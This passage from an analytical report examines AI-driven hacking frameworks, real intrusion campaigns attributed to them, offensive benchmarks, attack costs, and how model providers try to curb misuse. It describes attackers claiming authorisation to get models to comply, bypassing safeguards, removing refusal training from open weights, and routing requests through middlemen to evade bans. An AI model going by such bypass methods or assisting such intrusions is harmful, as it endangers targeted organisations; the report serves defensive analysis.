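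The dates don't settle the question either. Team Cymru last saw the program on the server on 30 January, 19 days before the campaign ended. The attacker may have removed it before the campaign ended, or only hidden it from outside view.

Amazon's description of the attacker's work fits a person using a chatbot better than it fits an agent. The AI services gave accurate instructions, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. An agent would have revised the plan itself, as the bakery agent did after its dead end. This evidence is not conclusive, because agents can also get stuck. The attacker may also have used CyberStrikeAI on only some of the victims.

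The Hacker News wrote that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks", which is more than Team Cymru's evidence supports. By October, the site was describing the FortiGate campaign as an earlier use of the tool, without mentioning that this was uncertain. CyberStrikeAI's records from the server could settle whether the attacker used it in the attacks, but neither Amazon nor Team Cymru has published any.

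### Twenty-one addresses

Team Cymru also searched for other copies of the program and found it at 21 internet addresses between 20 January and 26 February. The total includes ten addresses that Team Cymru last saw on or before 12 February. The other eleven were still active in the last four days of the search. Someone who moves the program to a new server adds an address to the total without adding a user.

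Team Cymru interpreted the count as a sharp rise in operational use because it had seen few copies when the project first appeared in November 2025. But many of the running copies, as with PentAGI, may have belonged to professional testers or curious people.

The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that investigators had found about 1,000 suspicious servers since October. JPCERT/CC, a Japanese organisation that coordinates responses to cyberattacks, was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most of the servers held tools such as ARTEX, so the increase from the earlier count of 21 does not measure the growth of CyberStrikeAI.

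### Forty-four agents in Japan

In October 2026, an attacker ran a copy of CyberStrikeAI that divided its work among 44 agents. The Hacker News reports that TrendAI identified at least 19 targeted organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and that the attacker also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The agents' jobs covered a whole intrusion, from searching for weaknesses to stealing data and writing a report. The platform also produced forms and fake login pages in Japanese, which an attacker can use to trick people into entering their passwords.

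It is unclear how many of the 19 organisations were broken into. TrendAI writes that they were "subjected to validation activity", meaning the platform checked whether suspected weaknesses were real. Some of these checks may not have confirmed a weakness, like the bakery agent's test at turn 3. Others may have been break-ins themselves, because the surest way to confirm that outsiders can read private data is to read some of it.

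TrendAI found the platform on one of three servers that attackers had left open to the internet. The other two belonged to campaigns with less AI in them:

- In the second campaign, a person led the attacks and used a language model to plan faster and write tools. It lasted 24 days in August and September. One target was a mapping server that still had its default password, from which the attacker stole land and business records, Windows passwords and email data.
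- In the third, an experienced operator had AI help with little more than writing tools and scripts. TrendAI estimates that this operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October.

The clearest account of stolen data comes from an attack that a person led, while The Hacker News reports no confirmed theft in the most automated of the three campaigns. This difference may reflect what the attackers happened to leave on each server more than what they achieved. TrendAI found no evidence that the three campaigns shared an operator and could not tell which AI models the attackers used.

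According to TrendAI's Japanese-language report, attackers still get in through outdated systems exposed to the internet and through misconfigurations, however much AI they use.

### Schools and universities in Africa and Latin America

Kaspersky's investigation of attacks on educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries shows most clearly where a person's work ended and the agent's began. Zeljka Zorz gives the sequence:

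| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Start | The attackers broke in by hand through a database server. |
| Next day or so | They looked around the network. |
| Next two weeks | They did nothing that Kaspersky could see. |
| First two minutes after they installed the agent | It examined the machine and gave itself a way to stay there. |
| About the next five hours | It mapped the domain, the group of computers and accounts that the institution manages together. |
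| A few days later, in under an hour | The attackers moved to other machines, collected passwords from several of them and exported a database. |
| Three to four days after they installed the agent | They had taken over domain administrator accounts. |

A domain administrator can control almost every computer and account in the domain, so an attacker who has such an account rarely needs any other.

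The timed bursts of activity add up to about six hours, less than a tenth of the three to four days. Zorz does not explain the gaps. The agent may have been waiting for its operator to choose the next goal, or working slowly to avoid notice. The two-week pause is also unexplained. The attackers might have been busy with other victims, or the person who broke in might have passed the access to someone else.

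Attackers have long used scripts to make a program survive a restart and to list what is on a machine, so doing both in two minutes is less remarkable than it looks. The later hour of moving between machines is better evidence of what the agent added, because that work depends on which passwords turn up and where they work. But the attackers had already got the agent past the institution's outer defences, which gave it an advantage.

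Kaspersky called its report the first detailed technical analysis of a real AI-automated attack on organisations, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026). CrowdStrike had published its account of Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX only days earlier, so that description is generous. Kaspersky also said CyberStrikeAI played the key role in the campaign. The timeline supports this for everything after the agent arrived, but not for the break-in.

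Kaspersky did not link the attackers to any known group. It thinks the operator spoke Chinese, partly because the scripts contained Chinese comments and the operator used a Chinese internet service. The comments are weak evidence, as with ARTEX, because the framework's developer is Chinese. The operator also restarted the command-and-control server mostly during business hours. That pattern is less likely than the comments to have been copied by accident, though an attacker could fake it to mislead investigators.

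### An internet provider, in 13 minutes

On 1 December 2026, Microsoft described a faster intrusion at an unnamed internet service provider. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes the case, and The Hacker News summarises it in *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

The attackers got in through an application the provider had built in-house and found a way to access a database. About seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, they were querying customer records, which included names, addresses and telephone numbers. Within 13 minutes of that command, they had placed webshells on three more servers.

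The attackers used the same route to get into all three servers. They found an application that let them upload a file to a neighbouring server, then repeated the method on others. Some of the compromised machines could not connect directly to the attackers' server, so within minutes the attackers set up a relay on a neighbouring machine that could. Several of these jobs ran at the same time.

The episode lasted a few hours, from the first recorded contact with the attackers' console until defenders contained it. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) includes Microsoft's warning that its timings cover only the activity it observed and exclude any earlier preparation.

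The difference between 13 minutes and the three to four days in Kaspersky's case also doesn't show that attackers became hundreds of times faster, because the two times measure different levels of access. A webshell gives an intruder control of part of one server, while a domain administrator account gives control of nearly the whole network. The agent at the schools needed only two minutes for its own first steps.

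The evidence that CyberStrikeAI was used is stronger here than in the FortiGate campaign. Compromised machines were communicating with an internet address that displayed a CyberStrikeAI console. Microsoft also recovered the attackers' commands. After a failed login, the next attempt used a different account or route, and when a small program misread its input, the attackers fixed it and ran it again. An AI agent working in a loop would leave this kind of trail, but so would a skilled person, though one person would struggle to keep it up across several jobs at once.

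Microsoft said the console links the operation to an attacker's copy of CyberStrikeAI but does not show how the operator and the AI divided the work, and it did not call the attack autonomous. Decipher is less careful and writes that the operation set up its relay "autonomously". The quoted parts of Microsoft's report do not rule out that the operator suggested the relay, much as Vapor Panda's operator gave ARTEX instructions at decision points.

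Microsoft saw the same behavior in seven more intrusions, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). The victims include a government body, a national rail operator, a retailer and two universities. Similar behavior is weaker evidence of which framework was used than a console is, because any agent that learns from failed attempts would behave in much the same way.

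During November, the attackers at the internet provider replaced the CyberStrikeAI console on their server with a modified copy of ARTEX, renamed Hounded. An investigator who looked at the server in October might have reported a CyberStrikeAI user, but one who first looked in December would have reported an ARTEX user. Because the labels on these cases describe only what was on a server at a particular time, counting attackers by framework could count the same people twice.

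### HexStrike AI: claims on criminal forums

Alarm about HexStrike AI began in September 2025, about a week after the US software company Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, a product that many organisations use to give staff remote access to their systems. Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing using HexStrike AI to exploit the flaws. Some claimed to have already done so, and some offered apparently vulnerable NetScaler machines for sale.

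Posts like these show little more than that criminals were interested. Someone who sells access has a reason to exaggerate. Finding a vulnerable machine requires only a scan, so an offer to sell one does not show that the seller got in, or that HexStrike AI found it. The real attacks on NetScaler in those weeks do not show that attackers used HexStrike AI either, because attackers were exploiting one of the three flaws before Citrix disclosed it.

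Confirmed cases since then are hard to find. The best official sign that criminals use HexStrike AI is its place on CISA's list of five frameworks, but CISA did not describe any attack in which they used it.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has linked the FortiGate firewall attacker to HexStrike AI, citing an article in The Hacker News (2026). This is the most specific lead, but neither Amazon nor Team Cymru mentions HexStrike AI in its account of the attacker, so the link needs better support before it counts as a confirmed use. If the link is real, the attacker had access to two of the five frameworks as well as ordinary AI services, and it would be even harder to work out which of them did what.

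HexStrike AI's design may partly explain the lack of reports. The victim sees only traffic from well-known hacking tools, which looks much the same when a person runs them. Investigators would usually need the attacker's machine or the AI application's records to establish that HexStrike AI was involved.

### PentAGI: one attacker who scanned

PentAGI is popular, but public reports appear to describe only one attacker's use of it in any detail. Google found that attacker scanning organisations in Asia, with no reported break-in.

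One explanation is that most of PentAGI's users are legitimate. Another is that criminals use it under other names. The attackers at the internet provider renamed their copy of ARTEX, and a customised platform built on PentAGI doesn't have to show PentAGI's name.

Careless operators are likely to be overrepresented among the known cases. Amazon and TrendAI both got their findings from servers that attackers had left open, and CrowdStrike tracked Vapor Panda through an exposed copy of ARTEX. An attacker who ran PentAGI or HexStrike AI on a properly secured server could break into an organisation and leave investigators only the traces of common hacking tools.

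## Do the frameworks give attackers new abilities, or only more speed and reach?

The evidence so far is strongest for speed and reach. Attackers who used the frameworks mostly relied on old techniques, but they attacked more organisations at once and followed up more leads than they could have by hand. The frameworks may also let beginners carry out attacks that only skilled attackers could before. Controlled tests suggest this is true for attacks on badly maintained servers, but no known campaign clearly shows a beginner doing it.

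### Old techniques and new attackers

CISA states in its alert that the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers, or the flaws they target. It says the frameworks increase the number of organisations an attacker can target and the variety of routes the attacker tries. Unit 42 studied the Cairn campaign and concluded, as Mirko Zorz reports, that AI raised the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. The attacks targeted familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords, faulty login checks and old, publicly known flaws.

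Cisco Talos and Italy's cybersecurity agency add that the tools lower the skill an attacker needs. Google's November report also mentions a "low barrier to entry" in a passage Otto quotes.

Both views can be right, because CISA is describing the attack and Talos is describing the attacker. If a beginner used a framework to break into the pottery shop through Nadia's seven steps, the shop's logs would show nothing new, but the beginner would have done something they couldn't have done a year earlier.

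An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would recruit beginners and professionals, give half of each group a framework, and set everyone the same targets:

- If beginners went from breaking into none of ten targets to six, the framework would be supplying skill.
- If professionals broke into eight either way, but took one day instead of five, it would be supplying speed.
- If professionals with the framework broke into targets that none of them could break into by hand, it would be supplying a new ability.

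Lin and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they compared AI agents with ten professionals on a university network. The agents were good at searching systematically and pursuing several attacks in parallel, but they raised more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces. The study included no beginners, so it can't show how much skill an agent replaces.

Real attacks are poor evidence of whether the frameworks give attackers new abilities, because investigators rarely know how skilled an attacker is. Amazon rated the FortiGate attacker's skill as low to medium, but nobody has established that CyberStrikeAI carried out those break-ins. Cairn's operators were skilled enough to customise it, and the attackers at the schools broke in by hand before they used an agent. The people asking for tutors on Russian-language forums evidently think the tools still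 take some learning.

### Nineteen models and 300 servers

The best controlled evidence on skill comes from a test with almost no human input. For *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) built 300 servers around 30 real flaws that became public between 2015 and 2025. Each server ran one flawed program alongside one or three programs with no known flaws, so the agent had to work out which to attack.

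The researchers connected 19 models, one at a time, to a simple agent with a memory and common hacking tools. They gave the agent the server's address and a short instruction to take control. A run succeeded if the agent obtained a shell, a connection through which it could run commands on the server.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, succeeding on 69.3 per cent of the servers that had one sound program and 68.7 per cent of those that had three. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The weakest model, from 2024, succeeded on 12.0 and 10.7 per cent. Success rates correlated strongly with the models' scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability, with coefficients of 0.89 and 0.83. The newest model tested came out in December 2025, so current models would probably do better.

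The headline figure counts a server as taken over if a model succeeded in any of its three attempts, so the success rate per attempt may be lower. If Gemini had succeeded only once on each server it took over, its rate per attempt would have been 23 per cent. A lower rate may not matter to an attacker who can retry freely, but it will matter to one who has to avoid notice.

The agents depended heavily on Metasploit, a standard collection of ready-made exploits. Gemini, whose training data ended in January 2025, exploited a flaw disclosed that April because Metasploit contained an exploit for it. The agents failed on some other flaws for which Metasploit had no exploit. The researchers attribute 46 per cent of failures to inadequate tools and another 42 per cent to models using the tools badly.

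This result supports both sides of the dispute. The attacks were old enough that someone had already packaged them, as CISA's view would predict. But the person giving the instruction didn't need to know which program had the flaw, which exploit matched it or how to recover from an error. Someone still had to set up the agent, and Luo's team did not test how a beginner would do with Metasploit alone.

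### Does the framework matter, or only the model?

If an ordinary coding agent hacks as well as a specialised framework, most of the ability comes from the model, and the framework mainly saves its operator some setup work.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They gave three general coding agents a task description and the standard tools of a penetration-testing operating system. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.5, outperformed every earlier purpose-built system in the comparison at almost every milestone. The other two, from OpenAI and Google, got no further than basic scanning, so being a coding agent is not enough to guarantee good results. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, 2026) reports that newer models substantially improve the results of an unchanged framework, and recommends testing a plain agent with the same model before crediting the framework's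 design.

Apart from Cairn's result in the Tencent competition, public tests of the five programs are scarce. One test, summarised on the programmers' news site daily.dev, ran PentAGI and other tools against a deliberately vulnerable web shop with 20 known flaws. Every tool received login details and a description of the shop's interface.

| Tool | Model | Flaws found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | – | 15 |
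| Claude | Opus 4.6 | 14 |
| PentAGI | DeepSeek v3.2 | 9 |
| Shannon | DeepSeek v3.2 | 6 |
| Strix | DeepSeek v3.2 | 1 |

PentAGI, Shannon and Strix used the same model, so the gap between nine flaws and one suggests that the framework matters too. Claude took ten minutes, while the specialised tools took four to six hours. The comparison seems to come from Escape, the company whose product won, and it covers only one application. It also measures finding flaws, which is easier than using them to get into a network.

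The framework's design may matter more when an attack has to cross several machines. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, reports that a research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best alternative did so in three. A good framework can therefore add a lot, but there is no comparable evidence for any of the five.

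### Why a test server is easier than a company

As in the Tencent competition, every target in Luo's test had a way in, whereas a company's server may have none. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) lists other defenses that the test servers lacked and real networks may have, including monitoring, limits on repeated requests and defenders who respond during the attack. The test also stopped once the agent controlled one machine, when an intruder who wants a company's customer records may still have most of the work to do.

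Other tests give very different success rates. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) collects rates ranging from 84 per cent for one agent to 13 and 18 per cent on two sets of critical flaws in real software. Different agents produced these figures, so the realism of the tests may explain only part of the gap. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, warn that current tests offer little guidance on which agent would do best against real targets.

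Longer attacks also give an agent more chances to fail. Markovic describes a review of 111 studies, which found that agents handle single stages well but lose track of passwords, machines and routes from one stage to the next. In one benchmark, only 31 per cent of attempts succeeded from start to finish. The review divides an attack into seven stages. If an agent had an 85 per cent chance of completing each stage, independently of the others, it would complete all seven about 32 per cent of the time (0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32).

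In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker ten times on each of two practice networks, both guarded by an AI defender that had started 30 minutes earlier. The attacker won all ten runs on the first network, which was modelled on a technology company, and took over between two and 12 machines. It won none on the second, which was modelled on a healthcare provider and a government agency.

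The networks differed mainly in layout and passwords. The first let an intruder move easily between machines and had preset passwords that the attacker could find, whereas the second separated its parts with internal barriers. In one run on the second network, the agent made more than 50,000 password guesses without success. Two networks are a small sample, but the second also appeared harder in earlier work, where an AI attacker with no opposition needed about four hours for the first and 48 for the second.

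The strongest controlled evidence that agents offer more than speed comes from *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested them on realistic networks with decoys. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 moved through one of the networks but did not take over all of it. Agents did much better when the researchers told them where the vulnerable pages were, so finding the weak spot was a large part of the difficulty. But the agents also found previously unknown flaws in popular applications. Few attackers can find such flaws themselves, so an agent that did it reliably would give the rest a new ability. The DIVD attack may already be an example, if the agent discovered those two zero-days itself.

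### What an intrusion costs

In one ARTEX intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion input tokens. Prices vary by provider and change often, so this example uses assumed prices of $0.30 per million tokens for a cheap model and $5 for an expensive one.

The discount for text the model has just read, known as cached input, lowers the bill. If *T* is the number of tokens in millions, *p* the normal price per million, *c* the cached share and *d* the cached price as a fraction of the normal one, the cost is

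*T* × *p* × (1 − *c* + *c* × *d*).

A planner keeps rereading its record, so much of its input can be cached. If 90 per cent is cached, at a tenth of the normal price, the bill is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of what it would be without caching, a cut of about four-fifths.

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price per million tokens | $0.30 | $5 |
| Cost without caching | $420 | $7,000 |
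| Cost with 90% cached | $80 | $1,330 |
| Equivalent in a human tester's days | 0.2 to 0.9 | 2.8 to 14.6 |

The last row uses the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester, or $480 for an eight-hour day. A security company would usually charge customers more. Lin and colleagues also report that some versions of their own agent cost $18 an hour, so running one for 24 hours costs $432, slightly less than one human working day.

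The choice of model therefore affects the cost more than the choice between person and machine. The whole intrusion costs less than a day of a tester's time with the cheap model, and about three working weeks of it with the expensive model and no caching. The estimate leaves out the cost of the text the models write, the servers and the operator's time. Attackers who run their agents on a victim's cloud account pay nothing for the model. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) also finds that useful attack capability needs only freely downloadable models and ordinary graphics processors.

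Lower costs also change which targets are worth attacking. Suppose a thief has a 1 per cent chance of getting into a small company. If an attempt takes a day of human work costing $480, it is worthwhile only if a successful break-in would bring in more than $48,000. If an agent's attempt costs $80, the threshold falls to $8,000, and many more small companies become worth attacking.

TrustedSec makes a similar argument about software. Attackers have preferred flaws in widely used products because one exploit works against thousands of victims, while studying one company's custom application took hours and taught them nothing they could use elsewhere. Many such applications have never been thoroughly tested. TrustedSec writes, "Limited attacker attention was never a control." An agent may use only old techniques against a neglected application, but the owner now faces an attack that nobody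 would have bothered to carry out before.

### How autonomous is "autonomous"?

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransom attack in which agents did in under ten hours what would normally take human teams about two weeks. The agents used more than 50 known techniques and no new zero-day. On the attacker's orders, they also wrote an 80-page audit of the victim's security. The attacker said during the ransom negotiations that the agents ran on specialised attack frameworks, but the investigators do not name any.

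Ten eight-hour working days are 80 hours, so the attack took roughly an eighth of the estimated time. No human team attacked the same network for comparison. The investigators describe the breach as autonomous, although a person directed the agents and negotiated the ransom.

"Autonomous" is more informative when it is attached to particular decisions. In the attacks that investigators have described in most detail, people and agents divided them roughly like this:

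| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which organisation to attack, and why | People |
| Which model to use | People. Cairn's operators seem to have switched to a stronger DeepSeek model when a target held out. |
| What to give the agent beforehand | People, including old keys and shared passwords |
| How to get in | People at the schools, agents in many of the Cairn operations |
| What to try next | Mostly agents, with instructions from Vapor Panda's operator at some points |
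| When to stop | The agent or the operator |
| What to do with the results | People, as in the ransom negotiation |

The agents had the most freedom in the middle of the attack, the stage with the most decisions. If each target took 16 human decisions by hand, as counted for the pottery shop, attacking 200 similar targets would take 3,200. With a framework, it would take 400, or two per target. Much of the extra reach comes from this reduction, which doesn't require an agent that hacks better than a person.

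The decisions left to people still take skill. A beginner can type in a domain name, but may not know which supplier has access to a ministry's network or what a leaked key from 2022 can be used for. The frameworks probably do more to lower the skill needed to attack *somebody* than the skill needed to attack a particular, well-defended organisation.

### Hundreds of exploits that mostly failed

The hundreds of mostly useless, probably AI-written exploits that followed the PHP patches of 21 October 2026 show that more speed doesn't always bring more ability. They are better evidence of how fast people can now produce code that looks like an exploit than of how fast attackers have become, though Otto presents them as a sign of the latter.

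It isn't clear who published them. Some may have come from researchers or curious programmers, and nothing connects them to the five frameworks. They are therefore weak evidence of how often ARTEX or Cairn would succeed with a new flaw.

The flood of exploits could also do harm even if most of them fail. If 300 appeared and one in 50 worked, an attacker would need to find only one of the six working ones. A skilled attacker can read the code or try it on a private copy of the software. A beginner may have to try each exploit on real targets, which takes longer and gives defenders more to notice. An agent could do the private testing for the beginner, provided it checks whether the exploit worked and doesn't just trust a message that looks like success. Markovic lists trusting such messages among the common failures of hacking agents.

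### Imitating a known group

Balassone's experiments also tested whether an attacker could use an agent to imitate another group. Investigators often identify a group partly by its techniques, which the research organisation MITRE lists in ATT&CK, a public catalogue. The researchers gave their agents the catalogue's descriptions of five groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) and told them to attack in those groups' styles.

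All 20 attacks began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, whichever group the agent was imitating. Differences appeared only when an attack got far enough into the network. In those cases, 55 to 80 per cent of the agent's techniques were in the official profile of the group it was imitating. The researchers conclude that individuals can now act like state groups, and that identifying attackers by technique is becoming unreliable.

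The second conclusion has better support than the first. Many groups share common techniques, so an attack that matches one group's profile at 70 per cent might match another's nearly as well. The agents also used at most about a third of the relevant techniques in any profile. They built no custom malware, did not encrypt their commands and did not cover their tracks. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, they took over the defender's management software and used it to send commands, a technique found in none of the five profiles. An investigator who saw this repeatedly might recognise the agent, but not the person or group behind it.

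Unrelated groups are therefore more likely to look alike to investigators than to pass convincingly for one another. In the 2026 cases, however, investigators relied mainly on evidence other than techniques. CrowdStrike relied partly on the language and timing of the operator's instructions to ARTEX, and Microsoft matched internet addresses. An agent's choice of techniques doesn't change either kind of evidence, although a careful attacker could disguise both.

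## Why do the AI models comply, and what can their providers do?

A framework needs a language model to plan an attack, so a refusal from the model would stop the attack. Models often comply because a request for an authorised test and a request for a crime can look the same, and the model can't check who gave permission. Providers can make misuse harder, but most of their methods work only while the model runs on servers they control.

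### Which models ran the attacks?

| Campaign | Models | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| CL-STA-1238, with Cairn | GLM 5.2 (13 operations), DeepSeek V4 Flash (8), DeepSeek V4 Pro (4) | – |
| Vapor Panda, with ARTEX | Mostly DeepSeek, plus a second commercial model | – |
| South Korean finance, with ARTEX | Claude, possibly others | Claude on a hosted service |
| FortiGate firewalls | Claude and DeepSeek | Hosted services |
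| Schools and universities, with CyberStrikeAI | – | Possibly the attackers' own server |

A dash marks an unconfirmed detail. Mirko Zorz reports Unit 42's figures for Cairn, and Zeljka Zorz reports that CrowdStrike couldn't identify ARTEX's second model. GLM is the model family of the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

Zhipu and DeepSeek release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. But the attackers who used GLM and DeepSeek may instead have used online services, which both companies and other firms offer for the same models. In a separate campaign, active in May 2026, Unit 42 found an attacker sending requests directly to DeepSeek's service.

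Hosted services are also easier to use, because running a large model yourself takes expensive hardware. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had to run the model on cloud servers with data-centre chips.

The attack on schools and universities is the most likely case of a local model, since Kaspersky says the model was on the attackers' command-and-control server. However, people also say a model "runs" on a server that only sends requests to a hosted model. Local use is therefore possible in three of the five campaigns but not confirmed in any.

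### The same request, with and without permission

A criminal attacking the pottery shop could send the model the same text as Nadia. Anthropic writes that the two cases differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and a model can't verify either from the text. Pasting in her contract wouldn't prove Nadia's authorization, because a criminal could paste in a forged one.

Like Cairn's operators, four other groups that CrowdStrike studied often claimed to be authorised, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026).

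A claim that appears in every request can't help a model tell testers from criminals. Suppose 990 of 1,000 identical requests come from real testers and ten from criminals, and all of them include the claim. The chance that any one request is criminal is 1 per cent both before and after the model reads the claim. If the model has only the text to go on, it can accept all 1,000 requests and assist ten crimes, or refuse them all and turn away 990 honest testers.

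Dividing the work among agents removes still more context. At the bakery, a worker agent might have been told only to open Monday's delivery sheet, which looks like ordinary office work.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the model used in most of the Cairn operations, show the effect of wording. The model refused most of the 30 requests that had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. But it never refused during ten tasks, each allowing up to 300 turns, that involved building an exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

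Neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused in the Cairn campaign. CAISI's result suggests that GLM might have complied even if the operators had claimed nothing, but CAISI's target was a practice copy of browser software, which is less suspicious than a stranger's live website.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and this training becomes part of the weights. It works best when the harm is obvious from the wording, which is rarely true of penetration testing.

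People can also bypass a model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in that comparison. CAISI, however, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 still refused most malicious requests when the testers used a publicly known bypass.

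Real attackers have had more success with Claude than Anthropic's test suggests. The four groups in CrowdStrike's study used mostly Claude models between May and August, and all four got around the safeguards. The findings are compatible because the test covered only simple techniques and Claude models differ in their safeguards.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate AI system that checks what goes into or comes out of the main model and can block it. For Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, Anthropic published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers use:

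| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sending out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, guessing passwords | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
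| Benign | Installing patches, reading logs, responding to a break-in | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Nadia's scan at step 3 might get through, but trying the shop's password at step 7 should be blocked, even though the owner has agreed to the test. Anthropic chose to refuse all 1,000 of the identical requests.

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work. Better classifiers can reduce both missed attacks and wrongly blocked work, but only when the malicious and legitimate requests differ.

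Zhipu announced similar protections for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, these include systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks.

### Account bans

A provider can close the accounts of attackers it catches. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to study, so it doesn't show how many accounts Anthropic banned in total or how many attackers it missed.

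OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards refused some of the attacker's requests during the campaign in May, and that it disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. But the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek. Unit 42's report mentions no similar action by DeepSeek, although the requests went through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have closed the account.

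Unit 42 thinks the attacker probably chose DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. Price may matter too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as comparable American models. Permissiveness can't be the only consideration, since the four groups CrowdStrike described mostly used Claude.

Bans also tend to come late. Some Cairn operations took only 20 minutes, and an attacker who loses one account can open another. Attackers can hide their identity by using a middleman. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests on to American models and make them harder to trace. The agencies were writing about companies that copy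 those models' abilities, but the attacker in the May campaign also used a middleman to send requests to Claude and OpenAI's models.

### Identity checks and shared warnings

Providers can also verify who their users are before allowing risky work. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defenders, and it offers Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted. Zhipu said it would limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking functions to verified users.

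These checks establish who the user is, but not whether the target's owner has agreed to a test. A verified tester could still attack a company without permission or mistype the target's address. Criminals can also steal a verified user's login. The Recon program that Google found in September was already sorting stolen logins for AI services.

A provider could ask each website's owner to confirm that they authorized the test. But this would add a step to every job, and it would ruin covert tests if the request reached the IT staff.

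Sharing data helps other companies recognise an attacker. Anthropic gave some of its findings on the banned accounts to the telecoms company Verizon for Verizon's yearly report on data breaches. Google Threat Intelligence Group covered misuse of Gemini, Google's own model, alongside other companies' tools in its September report. But such reports can take months. The newest activity in Anthropic's June analysis was more than two months old when it was published. Sharing also does little if the attacker's next provider doesn't act on the warning.

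### Once the weights are public

Almost all of these methods depend on the provider seeing the requests. An attacker who runs a downloaded model doesn't have to pass an identity check and has no account that the provider could close. No classifiers screen the requests unless the attacker installs them, and the provider learns nothing that it could share.

The weights include refusal training, but users can remove it by altering them. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, based on Anthropic's analysis, which is $6 per target if spread over 200 targets. Whoever pays for this can also publish the altered model for others to use for free. CAISI tested only what people could do by rewording their requests to GLM-5.2, so it treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

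Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, but acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model afterwards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Although a provider can quickly improve the classifiers on its own service, it can't change a copy of the model on somebody else's computer.

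How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

GLM-5.3 came closer still to the closed models. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release in April, did so in 56. The difference of 1.5 percentage points could easily be chance.

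Other open-weight models are weaker. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint US and UK test in July in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, on any of 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. GLM-5.3 came out weeks after that test. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models that hack nearly as well as the best models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The warning suits OpenAI's business, since it sells closed models, but Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3 support the concern.

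Keeping a model closed therefore seems to delay attackers' access to a given level of ability by months. The delay is useful if defenders fix their systems in the meantime.

### Do refusals hurt defenders?

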